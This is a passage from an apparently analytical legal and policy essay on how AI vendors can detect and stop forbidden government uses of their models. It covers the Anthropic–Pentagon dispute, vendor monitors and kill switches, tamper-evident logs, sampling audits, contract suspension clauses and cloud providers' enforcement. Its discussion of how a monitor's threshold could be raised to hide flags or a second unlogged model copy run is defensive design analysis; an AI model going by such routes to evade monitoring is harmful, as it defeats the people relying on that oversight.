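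Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He wrote it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, Anthropic, so his opinion is weak evidence. In February, OpenAI said that other labs had relied on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. That claim has better support, since Lin found six months later that it was true of Anthropic.

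### What Anthropic could see

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to The Washington Times (2026), it first reached the Defense Department through an arrangement with Palantir. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the following about that deployment:

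- Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts.
- A monitor records risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
- Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model.
- The model does not change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it.

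The usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit". If the department had started a mass surveillance programme, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a newspaper or a whistleblower. It could then have complained, asked its partner to act, or declined to supply the next model, but the existing copy would have kept working.

These findings are probably right, though much of the evidence comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an obvious motive to play down its control. The government had an equally strong motive to contradict him but didn't, and it even cited his description of the testing in its own favour.

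Anthropic can still influence a model on an isolated network through training. If it trains the model to refuse certain requests, the isolated copy will keep refusing them, even though nobody at the company knows who is asking. These refusals mattered a great deal in the litigation, but they are a poor substitute for a shutdown trigger, because the vendor has to choose them before delivery and can't tighten them later if a customer breaks its promise.

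### From the negotiations to the designation

For more than a year the two prohibitions caused no visible trouble. While both were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

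Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered a way to get exceptions. The department would have to call the company "in real time" and ask. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy itself. Still, an officer who has to phone a software company in the middle of an operation has a real problem, at least if the officer intends to keep the contract. (An officer who didn't could have skipped the call, and Anthropic would not have known.)

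An unnamed Anthropic executive then "questioned" Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplies operational software to the department. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability, the law, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before any action was taken against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

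On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

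Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order to the agencies, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

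Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction later that month. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

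### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the answer is that the two courts applied different definitions. Under the statute before Lin, the danger must come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, plant a malicious function in it or otherwise subvert it. The statute before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. A vendor that openly restricts its own product is easier to describe as a person manipulating how the product works than as an adversary planting malware.

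Michael's memo justifying the designation had warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but nothing in the record explained how Anthropic could do this. By the time Lin ruled on 27 August, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its distrust of Anthropic.

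She replied that many defence IT vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update. Anthropic differed only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the department's terms. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at positions taken openly in a contract negotiation. (An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, similarly calls the statute's words "espionage verbs".) She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper chance to respond.

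The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, reported at 192 F.4th 537. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. They found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk, and their summary gives three reasons:

1. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent some tasks.
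2. On more than one occasion these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation had left the department unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The department had notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections, and it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

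The first reason does not depend on remote access, so Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model does not rebut it. The other two are weaker. If the refusals include those the CDC encountered, those came from the commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. The majority also saw a dispute about the contract, but Lin saw only an unexplained question from one executive, which Amodei had settled before the designation.

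At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority had worried about how hard models are to inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" and reports Katsas's concern that it might not work as the government wants. Government lawyers had made a similar argument to Lin. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes them as saying that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like hardware. The worry is fair, but it applies equally to the models that the Pentagon buys from OpenAI and Google.

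Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of "supply chain risk", according to Clearinghouse. In its summary, she argues that Anthropic *did* meet the definition, which is presumably a mistake for "did not".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own statements suggest that Congress had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take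 the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### An empty trigger or a supply risk

A customer seems to have little reason to fear a shutdown clause unless the vendor can stop the service. But if the vendor can, the customer has to plan for the service stopping at a bad moment.

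The Pentagon feared a shutdown in mid-operation, which Anthropic had no technical means to cause, but the fear would be reasonable if the vendor ran the servers. A shutdown wouldn't require a hostile vendor, since a classifier could mistake a burst of messages about a bombing for plans to carry one out, and suspend the responders' account. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. His argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having a kill switch, because a commander who doesn't know whether a use is allowed, or whether the model will refuse it, may have to plan without the model.

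Anthropic's case is worse for vendors than the dilemma suggests, because the Pentagon designated it a supply risk even though it had no switch. OpenAI says it runs the servers, filters and classifiers, which is close to having a switch, yet the Pentagon signed with it the same day that Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. So having a switch doesn't explain which company got the label. The clearest difference is that only OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes".

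One dispute is weak grounds for a vendor to conclude that giving up technical control earns very little goodwill and that it should keep some. This dispute is especially weak evidence because a court found that the government was punishing a critic. A less hostile government might well care whether the vendor can switch the service off. Either way, the vendor has a stronger bargaining position if it can show that a stop would be narrow and predictable, and that the customer could survive it.

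### Making a stop less dangerous

The simplest measure is to suspend one workload at a time. The vendor gives each of the ministry's projects its own access key, which works only for certain functions. The key for drafting letters, for example, doesn't accept audio. If the vendor suspects bulk listening, it revokes the transcription key and leaves the others active.

This works well when the forbidden use needs a function that the essential work doesn't. It works only partly for the ministry, because the emergency line also uses transcription. The line therefore needs its own key, and the ministry could run telephone recordings through that key. A cap on volume would help. The emergency line normally handles 400 calls a day, so the ministry would have no legitimate reason to submit 40,000 except in a disaster, when the cap would do the most harm. The contract could let the ministry lift the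 cap itself for 72 hours, provided that the vendor gets an immediate alert and a reviewer examines the traffic afterwards.

The same idea would have improved the exception that Michael described. The customer would declare an emergency, carry on, and answer for it later, instead of calling the vendor for permission. The vendor would have no say during the operation but would get a dated record that the customer relied on the exception. This would make it hard to run a surveillance programme for a year on emergency declarations without anyone noticing, though it wouldn't prevent a single disastrous misuse.

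Notice periods also protect the customer, and the Anthropic case gives some idea of how long they need to be. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, even as he called it a risk to national security. Some civilian agencies, however, cut Claude off within a day. So a single notice period for the whole contract would be too short for some workloads and longer than necessary for others.

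But notice, like a cure period, gives the ministry time to finish what it is doing. Long notice is therefore better suited to termination, where the customer has to rebuild its systems, than to suspending a suspected forbidden use.

A fallback vendor makes a stop even safer. If the ministry keeps a second company's model connected and tested, the emergency line can switch over in minutes, and the ministry would struggle to call the first vendor a threat to public safety. But the surveillance programme can switch over too, in which case the first vendor has left the programme without ending it. Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. A possible answer is for the fallback contract to include the same named prohibition, but a vendor can't insist on that by itself.

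### Evidence that doesn't hand over the secrets

None of these measures lets the vendor see what the ministry is doing. A ministry with lawful secrets also has good reason not to let a foreign company's staff read its files. So the vendor needs evidence it can get without full access.

Monitoring could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov already produces, which nobody outside the department can currently read. The contract could entitle the vendor to weekly totals of requests that scored above a threshold, broken down by function and key. Totals reveal much less than prompts do. They would not prove a breach, since classifiers raise false alarms, but a jump from 50 flagged requests a week to 5,000 would be a good reason for an inspection. Before signing, the parties would have to agree who can change the classifier and its threshold, because a ministry could raise the threshold to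 hide flags and a vendor could lower it to generate them.

An inspection needs records that the ministry hasn't edited, and there is a standard technique for that. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one comma gives a completely different fingerprint. The logging software calculates each new fingerprint from two things, the latest record and the fingerprint before it:

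*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Every night the ministry sends the latest fingerprint to the vendor and to an independent reviewer. If the ministry later deletes record 4,012, every fingerprint from that point on changes, and the last one no longer matches the copy that the reviewer holds. The fingerprints don't disclose the recordings. (Short, predictable records are an exception, because someone could guess the text and check the guess, so the software should mix a secret random number into each one.)

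The reviewer can then inspect a sample. The reviewer picks the record numbers at random, after the ministry has sent the fingerprints, and the ministry has to open exactly those records. This deals with the problem of an inspector who reads only the files that the ministry has selected. If a share *p* of the records involves forbidden use, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one of them with probability

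1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are forbidden, a reviewer who samples 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are forbidden, that chance falls to about 26%, and the reviewer needs a sample of about 3,000 to bring it back to 95%.

Sampling is therefore good at catching large programmes but bad at checking compliance with low limits. The redrafted clause allowed the ministry to process the private communications of 200 residents in any 30 days. If the ministry makes a million recordings a month, with one resident in each, 200 recordings are 0.02% of the total. The reviewer would have to open about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one of those 200, and a single recording would be within the limit. For a limit that low, the reviewer would need a different method, such as a program that runs inside the ministry's network and reports only the count.

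The chain of fingerprints also can't show that the ministry logged everything. On the vendor's cloud, the vendor can easily check this by comparing the number of records with the number of requests it billed, and on a partner's cloud, the partner can do the same. But on its own machines, the ministry could run a second copy of the model with the logging off.

To prevent that, the vendor could encrypt the model so that it opens only on a processor that can prove it is running software that includes the log. The key could expire every month unless the vendor renewed it. This would give the vendor a record of the use and a way to switch the model off, even on hardware that it doesn't own. But the ministry would have the processor in its own building and could take as long as it liked to break the protection. The ministry would also depend on the vendor's goodwill every month, which is more or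 less what Michael accused Anthropic of wanting.

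## Whether the law lets the vendor stop

A vendor may be able to switch the service off without having the legal right to do so. If it suspends the ministry's account without a ground in the contract, it is in breach, however good its motives. The ministry can then claim its losses, such as the extra cost of a hurried replacement, and can end the contract if the interruption is serious enough.

Whether the vendor may stop depends largely on how the contract describes the ground for stopping. For example, a vendor might suspend transcription and then learn that the recordings are thirty years of court hearings after all.

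| The vendor may suspend... | What a court would ask | Is the mistaken vendor liable? |
|---|---|---|
| "if the Ministry breaches paragraph 1" | Did the ministry breach it? | Yes |
| "if the Vendor reasonably believes that the Ministry has breached paragraph 1" | Did the vendor have reasonable grounds at the time? | Only if its grounds were poor |
| "if the Vendor, in its sole discretion, considers it necessary" | Did the vendor decide honestly and rationally? | Probably not, unless it ignored something obvious |
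| "at any time, on 30 days' notice" | Did the vendor give notice? | No |

"Reasonably believes" is a stricter standard than "sole discretion". St John's Chambers' *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (2018) quotes the British judge Lord Sumption on the difference. Reasonableness is "an external, objective standard" that a judge applies to the outcome of someone's thinking. Rationality concerns the thinking itself, which must be in good faith and logically connected to the evidence. A vendor could therefore act rationally on a suspicion that a judge would find too weakly supported to be reasonable.

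### How courts review a party's own judgment

Even "sole discretion" has limits in English law. Courts typically read into such clauses a duty to decide honestly and not capriciously, perversely or arbitrarily (Foxton, 2018, *Controlling contractual discretions*).

The leading case concerns Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker, who disappeared in the mid-North Atlantic early on 11 May 2009. BP, which managed the ship, thought he had most likely thrown himself overboard, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza (Appellant) v BP Shipping Limited and another (Respondents)* (2015). His contract paid no death benefit if BP thought he had died by his own wilful act, so his widow received nothing. JHA's *Supreme Court sets standard of review of contractual decisions* (2015) recounts that the trial judge saw real uncertainty, since Braganza might have gone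 out on deck to work and had an accident.

The widow won by three votes to two. Courts now review such decisions much as they review decisions by public officials. A&O Shearman's *Contractual discretion* (2015) advises that the decision-maker must consider the right matters and reach a reasonable outcome. The majority suggested that a less likely conclusion needs stronger evidence, but RPC's *Supreme Court clarifies the limits on contractual discretion* notes that two judges dissented on this.

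US courts reach a similar result through the duty of good faith implied in contracts. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), the company that ran the SAT suspected that someone else had taken Brian Dalton's second exam. His score had risen by 410 points and the handwriting looked different. The contract let the company cancel doubtful scores after giving the student a chance to submit information. Dalton sent evidence that he had been ill the first time and that witnesses remembered him at the second exam. The company did not look into it, and New York's highest court held that this broke the contract. The court ordered the company to consider the evidence properly but did not require it to release the score.

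In both cases the decision-maker lost because of what it had failed to consider. The vendor should therefore ask the ministry about the recordings, before suspending or very soon afterwards, and record why the answer didn't satisfy it. Secret wiretapping by a ministry is a serious allegation, and a jump in usage might not be enough to support it if the vendor never asked.

English courts would probably review a vendor's decision less strictly than they reviewed BP's. RPC says employment contracts may attract closer scrutiny, and Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes a "lukewarm reception" for *Braganza* in commercial cases. The courts are also still unsure how to distinguish a contractual discretion, which they review, from an absolute right, which they don't.

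### The duty to keep performing

If the customer were a US federal agency, the vendor could be right about the facts and still have to keep the service running.

The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The November 2025 version of the *Disputes* clause keeps its old number, 52.233-1, and Mondaq's *FAR Overhaul Series* finds the disputes process essentially unchanged in substance. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the rewritten rules since 1 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* describes a proposal that would make them permanent.

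The Department of Energy's *Part 33* (2025) reproduces the rewritten text, under which a dispute goes as follows:

1. The contractor submits a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who handles the contract for the agency. If it wants more than $100,000, it must certify that the claim is accurate and made in good faith.
2. The contracting officer decides. On a certified claim, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a later date. If the officer misses the deadline, the contractor can treat the claim as denied.
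3. The contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. If it does neither, the decision is final.
4. Until the dispute is over, the contractor "must proceed diligently with performance of this contract". It also "must comply with any decision of the Contracting Officer".

So an employee of the customer decides, and the decision binds the vendor until a board or a court reverses it. In the first 60 days, an agency that transcribed 40,000 recordings a day would transcribe 2.4 million. One useful option for the vendor is a claim that asks for an interpretation of the contract instead of money. The vendor could request a ruling on what "surveillance" covers before anyone has used the system for surveillance, at least if the two sides already disagree.

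The duty to keep performing covers disputes "arising under the contract", meaning those in which another clause provides the relief the contractor wants. If no other clause does, the dispute only "relates to" the contract, and the basic text doesn't require the contractor to keep performing during it. A dispute over a broken promise not to spy on residents could easily fall outside the duty, because contracts often don't attach a remedy to such a promise.

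A variant called Alternate I closes the gap by adding the words "or relating to". Pentagon contracting officers must use it for aircraft, missile systems and similar purchases, and whenever they determine that continued performance is "vital to the national security". An officer buying a model for classified networks could easily make that finding. Alternate I also requires the officer to consider financing the contractor's work during such a dispute, which helps a contractor that is running out of money but doesn't help one that objects to what the agency is doing.

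The General Services Administration's clause for commercial purchases, *552.212-4*, more explicitly bars a supplier from suspending the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract". A supplier that believes the agency is in breach must use the disputes process and continue to perform. The exception may not cover a right to suspend that appears only in the supplier's own terms, such as an acceptable-use policy, because this provision takes precedence over those terms, as GSA clarified in the Federal Register (2018).

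OpenAI's terms for sales to federal agencies through GSA, approved on 30 April 2026, let it suspend the service if the law requires it, or to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". That term covers any use that could reasonably result in a "credible risk of harm" or an infringement of third parties' rights, so it arguably includes bulk surveillance. OpenAI could perhaps switch off transcription on this ground. But it must keep performing and obey the contracting officer during a dispute, so the officer could order transcription back on the next day.

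### When a government breach excuses the contractor

A contractor may also be able to stop because the government broke the contract first. Under general contract law, a *material breach* by one side frees the other from having to perform further. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, lists what courts should weigh in deciding whether a breach is material: how much of the expected benefit the injured party loses, whether money can make up for that loss, how much the breaching party would forfeit, whether the breaching party is likely to fix the breach, and whether it acted in good faith.

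This sometimes works against the government. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), a contractor painting military housing believed the government had accepted the quality of a sample house. The contracting officer was evasive about whether it had, and the contractor finished most of the job to that standard before the government rejected the work. A federal appeals court held that the government's conduct was a material breach that excused him from continuing.

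A forbidden use of an AI model is a more awkward case. The agency is still paying, and probably paying more if it is transcribing more audio, so it can argue that the vendor has lost nothing. The vendor would answer that the prohibition was an essential part of the bargain and that money can't make up for its breach. The vendor would be better off if the contract said so. Even then, the agency could argue that Alternate I required the vendor to keep performing while a tribunal considered the breach.

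A vendor that stops the service and turns out to be wrong is itself in breach. The agency can terminate the contract for default, buy a replacement and charge the vendor the extra cost. The termination also counts against the vendor when it bids for other federal work. The government can also act outside contract law, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A cautious general counsel would probably advise the vendor to keep the service running and file a claim.

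### Other transactions and prime contractors

The Pentagon's AI deals may fall outside these rules. Its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were *other transaction agreements*, which are US government agreements made outside the standard procurement rules. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported OpenAI's award. In March 2026, Tillipman could not tell whether OpenAI's classified deal took the same form. It probably did, because the papers that The Intercept later obtained describe the deal as an update of the 2025 agreement.

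The Pentagon's guide, which Tillipman cites, confirms that the Contract Disputes Act, the statute behind the claims process, does not cover other transactions. The parties can copy that process into their agreement but don't have to. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, for instance, has its own section on disputes and termination. A vendor with enough bargaining power could therefore get a right to suspend that no contracting officer can override, while a weaker vendor could have to perform whatever happens. If the agreement doesn't address the question, the vendor presumably has to rely on material breach.

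A vendor that supplies its model through a prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, normally has to persuade that company to bring a claim for it. Under the Disputes clause, a claim is a demand by "one of the contracting parties", and the vendor isn't one. The prime contractor may not want to accuse an important customer of illegal surveillance. When the Pentagon used Claude through Palantir, for example, Anthropic's rights under that arrangement would have depended on its contract with Palantir.

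Suspending the prime contractor isn't much easier. The contractor still owes the agency a working service, so if the vendor cuts it off without a clear right to do so, the contractor can pass its losses on to the vendor. The use limit and the right to suspend therefore have to appear in both contracts, in matching words.

### When the facts are secret

Even a vendor with a direct claim and a good clause may never get a ruling, because the evidence is classified. The main precedent is a dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to build for the Navy. According to Midpage's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*, the contract was worth $4.8 billion, and when the companies fell behind schedule, the Navy terminated it for default and demanded about $1.35 billion back.

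The companies argued that they had fallen behind only because the government had not shared what it already knew about stealth technology (Chesney, 2011, *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision*). To test that defence, a court had to find out what the government knew, but the acting Air Force secretary warned that further exchange of evidence would risk disclosing military secrets. The trial court concluded that it could not rule on the defence. It then found the companies in default, although they had produced enough unclassified evidence to make their argument plausible.

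The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). It held that when secrecy prevents a court from deciding a plausible defence, the court should leave the parties where they were on the day they filed suit. The government therefore could not recover its $1.35 billion through the courts, nor could the companies obtain more money. Fed Circuit Blog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* quotes the Court's reasoning that both sides had "assumed the risk that state secrets would prevent the adjudication" of such claims.

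The outcome may depend largely on whether the service is on or off when the suit is filed. Suppose an agency runs the model on a classified network and the vendor suspects a forbidden use. If the vendor keeps the service running and sues, and secrecy stops the case, the service presumably stays on. If the vendor suspends the service first and the agency sues for its money back, the same rule might leave the service off and the money with the vendor. The duty to keep performing pushes the vendor towards the first course, in which it would presumably fail to stop the service. The comparison with the A-12 case is imperfect, because that case concerned past payments and not a continuing service.

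The vendor would also need enough unclassified evidence to make its case plausible. A trigger that depends on why an analyst searched a classified file is unlikely to produce any. A trigger that depends on total hours of audio is more likely to, provided the parties agree before signing that the totals will stay unclassified.

### Whether OpenAI could terminate

OpenAI devotes one sentence to what it could do if the Pentagon violates their agreement: "As with any contract, we could terminate it". This overstates what contracts in general allow. The standard Disputes clause requires a contractor to keep performing during a dispute, and OpenAI accepted the same duty in its GSA terms. The "Termination" section of those terms gives OpenAI no right to terminate for the customer's breach, and an addendum makes any termination by OpenAI subject to the disputes process.

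The Pentagon agreement is separate, and if it is an other transaction, it could contain a real right to terminate, but outsiders can't check whether it does. In Washington Technology, Tillipman points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the provisions on notice, cure and disputes, any of which could greatly weaken that right. Long notice or a right to cure would give the Pentagon time to finish, just as it would give the ministry time. A dispute clause copied from the standard rules would require OpenAI to keep performing until the dispute was resolved.

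The government completely blacked out a section of the 27 February amendment headed "System Oversight", which may contain some of the missing terms. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers it received, so OpenAI may have negotiated something that those companies did not. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complains that the Pentagon has released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for any of its AI suppliers.

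Tillipman's main objection would apply even if the vendor's right to terminate were legally secure. By the time a vendor terminates, the forbidden use has already happened. Termination also ends the uses nobody objects to, which gives the vendor a reason to hesitate. The government may also refuse to stop using the technology. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

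A credible threat to terminate might still deter a customer that depends on one vendor. But the Pentagon could probably manage without any one vendor because, according to Warren, it had announced agreements with eight AI companies by 1 May 2026.

### Terms to get in writing

A vendor that wants to be able to stop a forbidden use while it is happening needs a right to suspend, and can't safely leave that right to general law. A clause for a US agency might read:

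> 1. The Vendor may suspend any function that it reasonably believes the Agency is using for a forbidden purpose. A suspension under this clause is not a failure to perform, and the Vendor need not restore the function until the tribunal named in paragraph 3 orders it to.
> 2. If the Vendor acted honestly and on reasonable grounds, it owes no damages for the suspension, even if the tribunal finds that there was no forbidden use. It must refund the fees for the suspended period.
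> 3. [Named tribunal] will decide within 21 days whether the suspension continues.
> 4. Within 90 days of signature, the Agency will sponsor two of the Vendor's outside lawyers for the security clearances they would need in such a dispute.
> 5. If secrecy prevents the tribunal from deciding, the suspension continues.

The first paragraph deals with the duty to keep performing. A contracting officer has little freedom to accept that paragraph in a standard contract, where the Disputes clause is compulsory, so it is realistic mainly in an other transaction. Under the second, the agency bears most of the cost of an honest mistake. The agency could fairly ask for something in return, such as a list of emergency functions that the vendor may never suspend.

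Parties can also name a tribunal more easily in an other transaction. Under the standard rules, an agency may not require a company to accept arbitration to win the contract, any agreement to arbitrate must cap the amount the arbitrator can award, and arbitration can be binding only as the agency's guidelines allow. The parties to an other transaction can choose a court, an arbitrator or an independent expert.

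The vendor's lawyers need security clearances before a dispute begins, because the government grants clearances and could delay them once it is the opponent. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. OpenAI's agreement provides for cleared engineers and researchers, but its published excerpts don't mention lawyers. Cleared lawyers can argue about classified evidence that the tribunal can consider, but they can't help if the government uses the state-secrets privilege to remove evidence from the case.

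The fifth paragraph covers that situation, and the Pentagon would probably resist it more than any of the others. It removes the agency's incentive to invoke secrecy to keep the service running, but it also lets a vendor with a reasonable but mistaken suspicion shut down a lawful secret programme for good. A possible compromise is to let the suspension lapse after 60 days unless a cleared inspector from outside the agency confirms that the suspicion is justified. The inspector could read the files without disclosing them to the vendor.

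## Cloud acceptable-use enforcement, where the vendor judges

Under most cloud contracts, the vendor decides whether a customer has broken its acceptable-use policy, without an inspector or special tribunal, and it can usually act the same day. Vendors usually enforce these policies against spammers and fraudsters, but governments sometimes buy cloud services on the same standard terms. In 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms against a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

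### The suspension clauses of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

Under their published terms, the three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, each decide for themselves whether a shutdown trigger has fired.

| Provider | How sure the provider must be | Notice and time to fix | How much it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | It must reasonably determine that a ground exists | Suspension takes effect on notice, with no time to fix the problem first | Any part or all |
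| Microsoft Azure | Not stated for ordinary services; a "reasonable basis to believe" for AI services | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | Only as much as is reasonably necessary |
| Google Cloud | It must become "aware" of a violation | 24 hours to correct it, with exceptions | All or part, until the customer corrects the violation |

AWS (2026) has the broadest clause, which lets it suspend a customer that has broken no rule if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". If residents in the ministry's recordings threatened to sue, AWS could arguably suspend on that basis without deciding whether the recordings were surveillance. It may also terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which presumably include requests that aren't legally binding. For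 particular files that break the law or its policies, AWS instead gives the customer two business days to remove them.

Google Cloud's contract gives the customer 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable-use policy, but Google can probably suspend the customer without waiting. Another paragraph of the same clause lets it suspend immediately for any breach of the contract's "Restrictions", which include a ban on violating the policy. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google also gave itself a right in September 2026 to terminate without a cure period when it reasonably determines that a breach can't be cured.

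Microsoft is the only one of the three that promises to suspend no more than necessary, but its standard of proof is less clear. It needs a reasonable basis before it limits an AI service, yet under its separate AI services code of conduct, it may at its "sole discretion" cut off a customer it has "deemed" to be in violation. Courts review those two standards differently, and a suspended customer would argue for the stricter reasonable-basis standard.

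The policies contain little about surveillance. AWS (2021) forbids illegal activity and use that violates "the rights of others", and Microsoft's general list has similar wording. Microsoft's code of conduct bans "ongoing surveillance" of a person without valid consent, but it covers only AI services, so it doesn't obviously apply to an archive of recordings. Google Cloud bans recording communications without consent, but only where the law requires consent. This trigger therefore depends on illegality, and a government can usually exempt its own agencies from such laws.

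The providers also differ in what customer data they let themselves examine. Google reserves the right to review a customer's data when it investigates a possible violation. AWS promises not to access content except to run the service or comply with the law, though it may investigate suspected violations and the customer must help remedy them. Microsoft shaped the Israeli ministry case by deciding not to read the customer's content during its investigation.

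### How Microsoft cleared its customer and then suspended it

The ministry bought software, storage and AI services such as translation from Microsoft on standard commercial terms. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of October 2023. According to a later AP article in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it transcribed, translated and checked against its own targeting systems.

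Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on its government cloud, which other companies supplied.

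On 6 August The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, published the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency, had been using Azure since 2022 to store phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's slogan for the project was "A million calls an hour". Sources put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a Dutch data centre, according to a later Guardian report that the Irish Examiner republished as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Microsoft told The Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to BHRRC's *Media response*.

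On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, for which it hired the law firm Covington & Burling, working with a technical consultancy. It also stated publicly that its standard terms prohibited the use The Guardian had described. The company had interpreted its terms before it finished establishing the facts. This helped everyone, because the argument could then be about what the unit had stored rather than what "the rights of others" meant.

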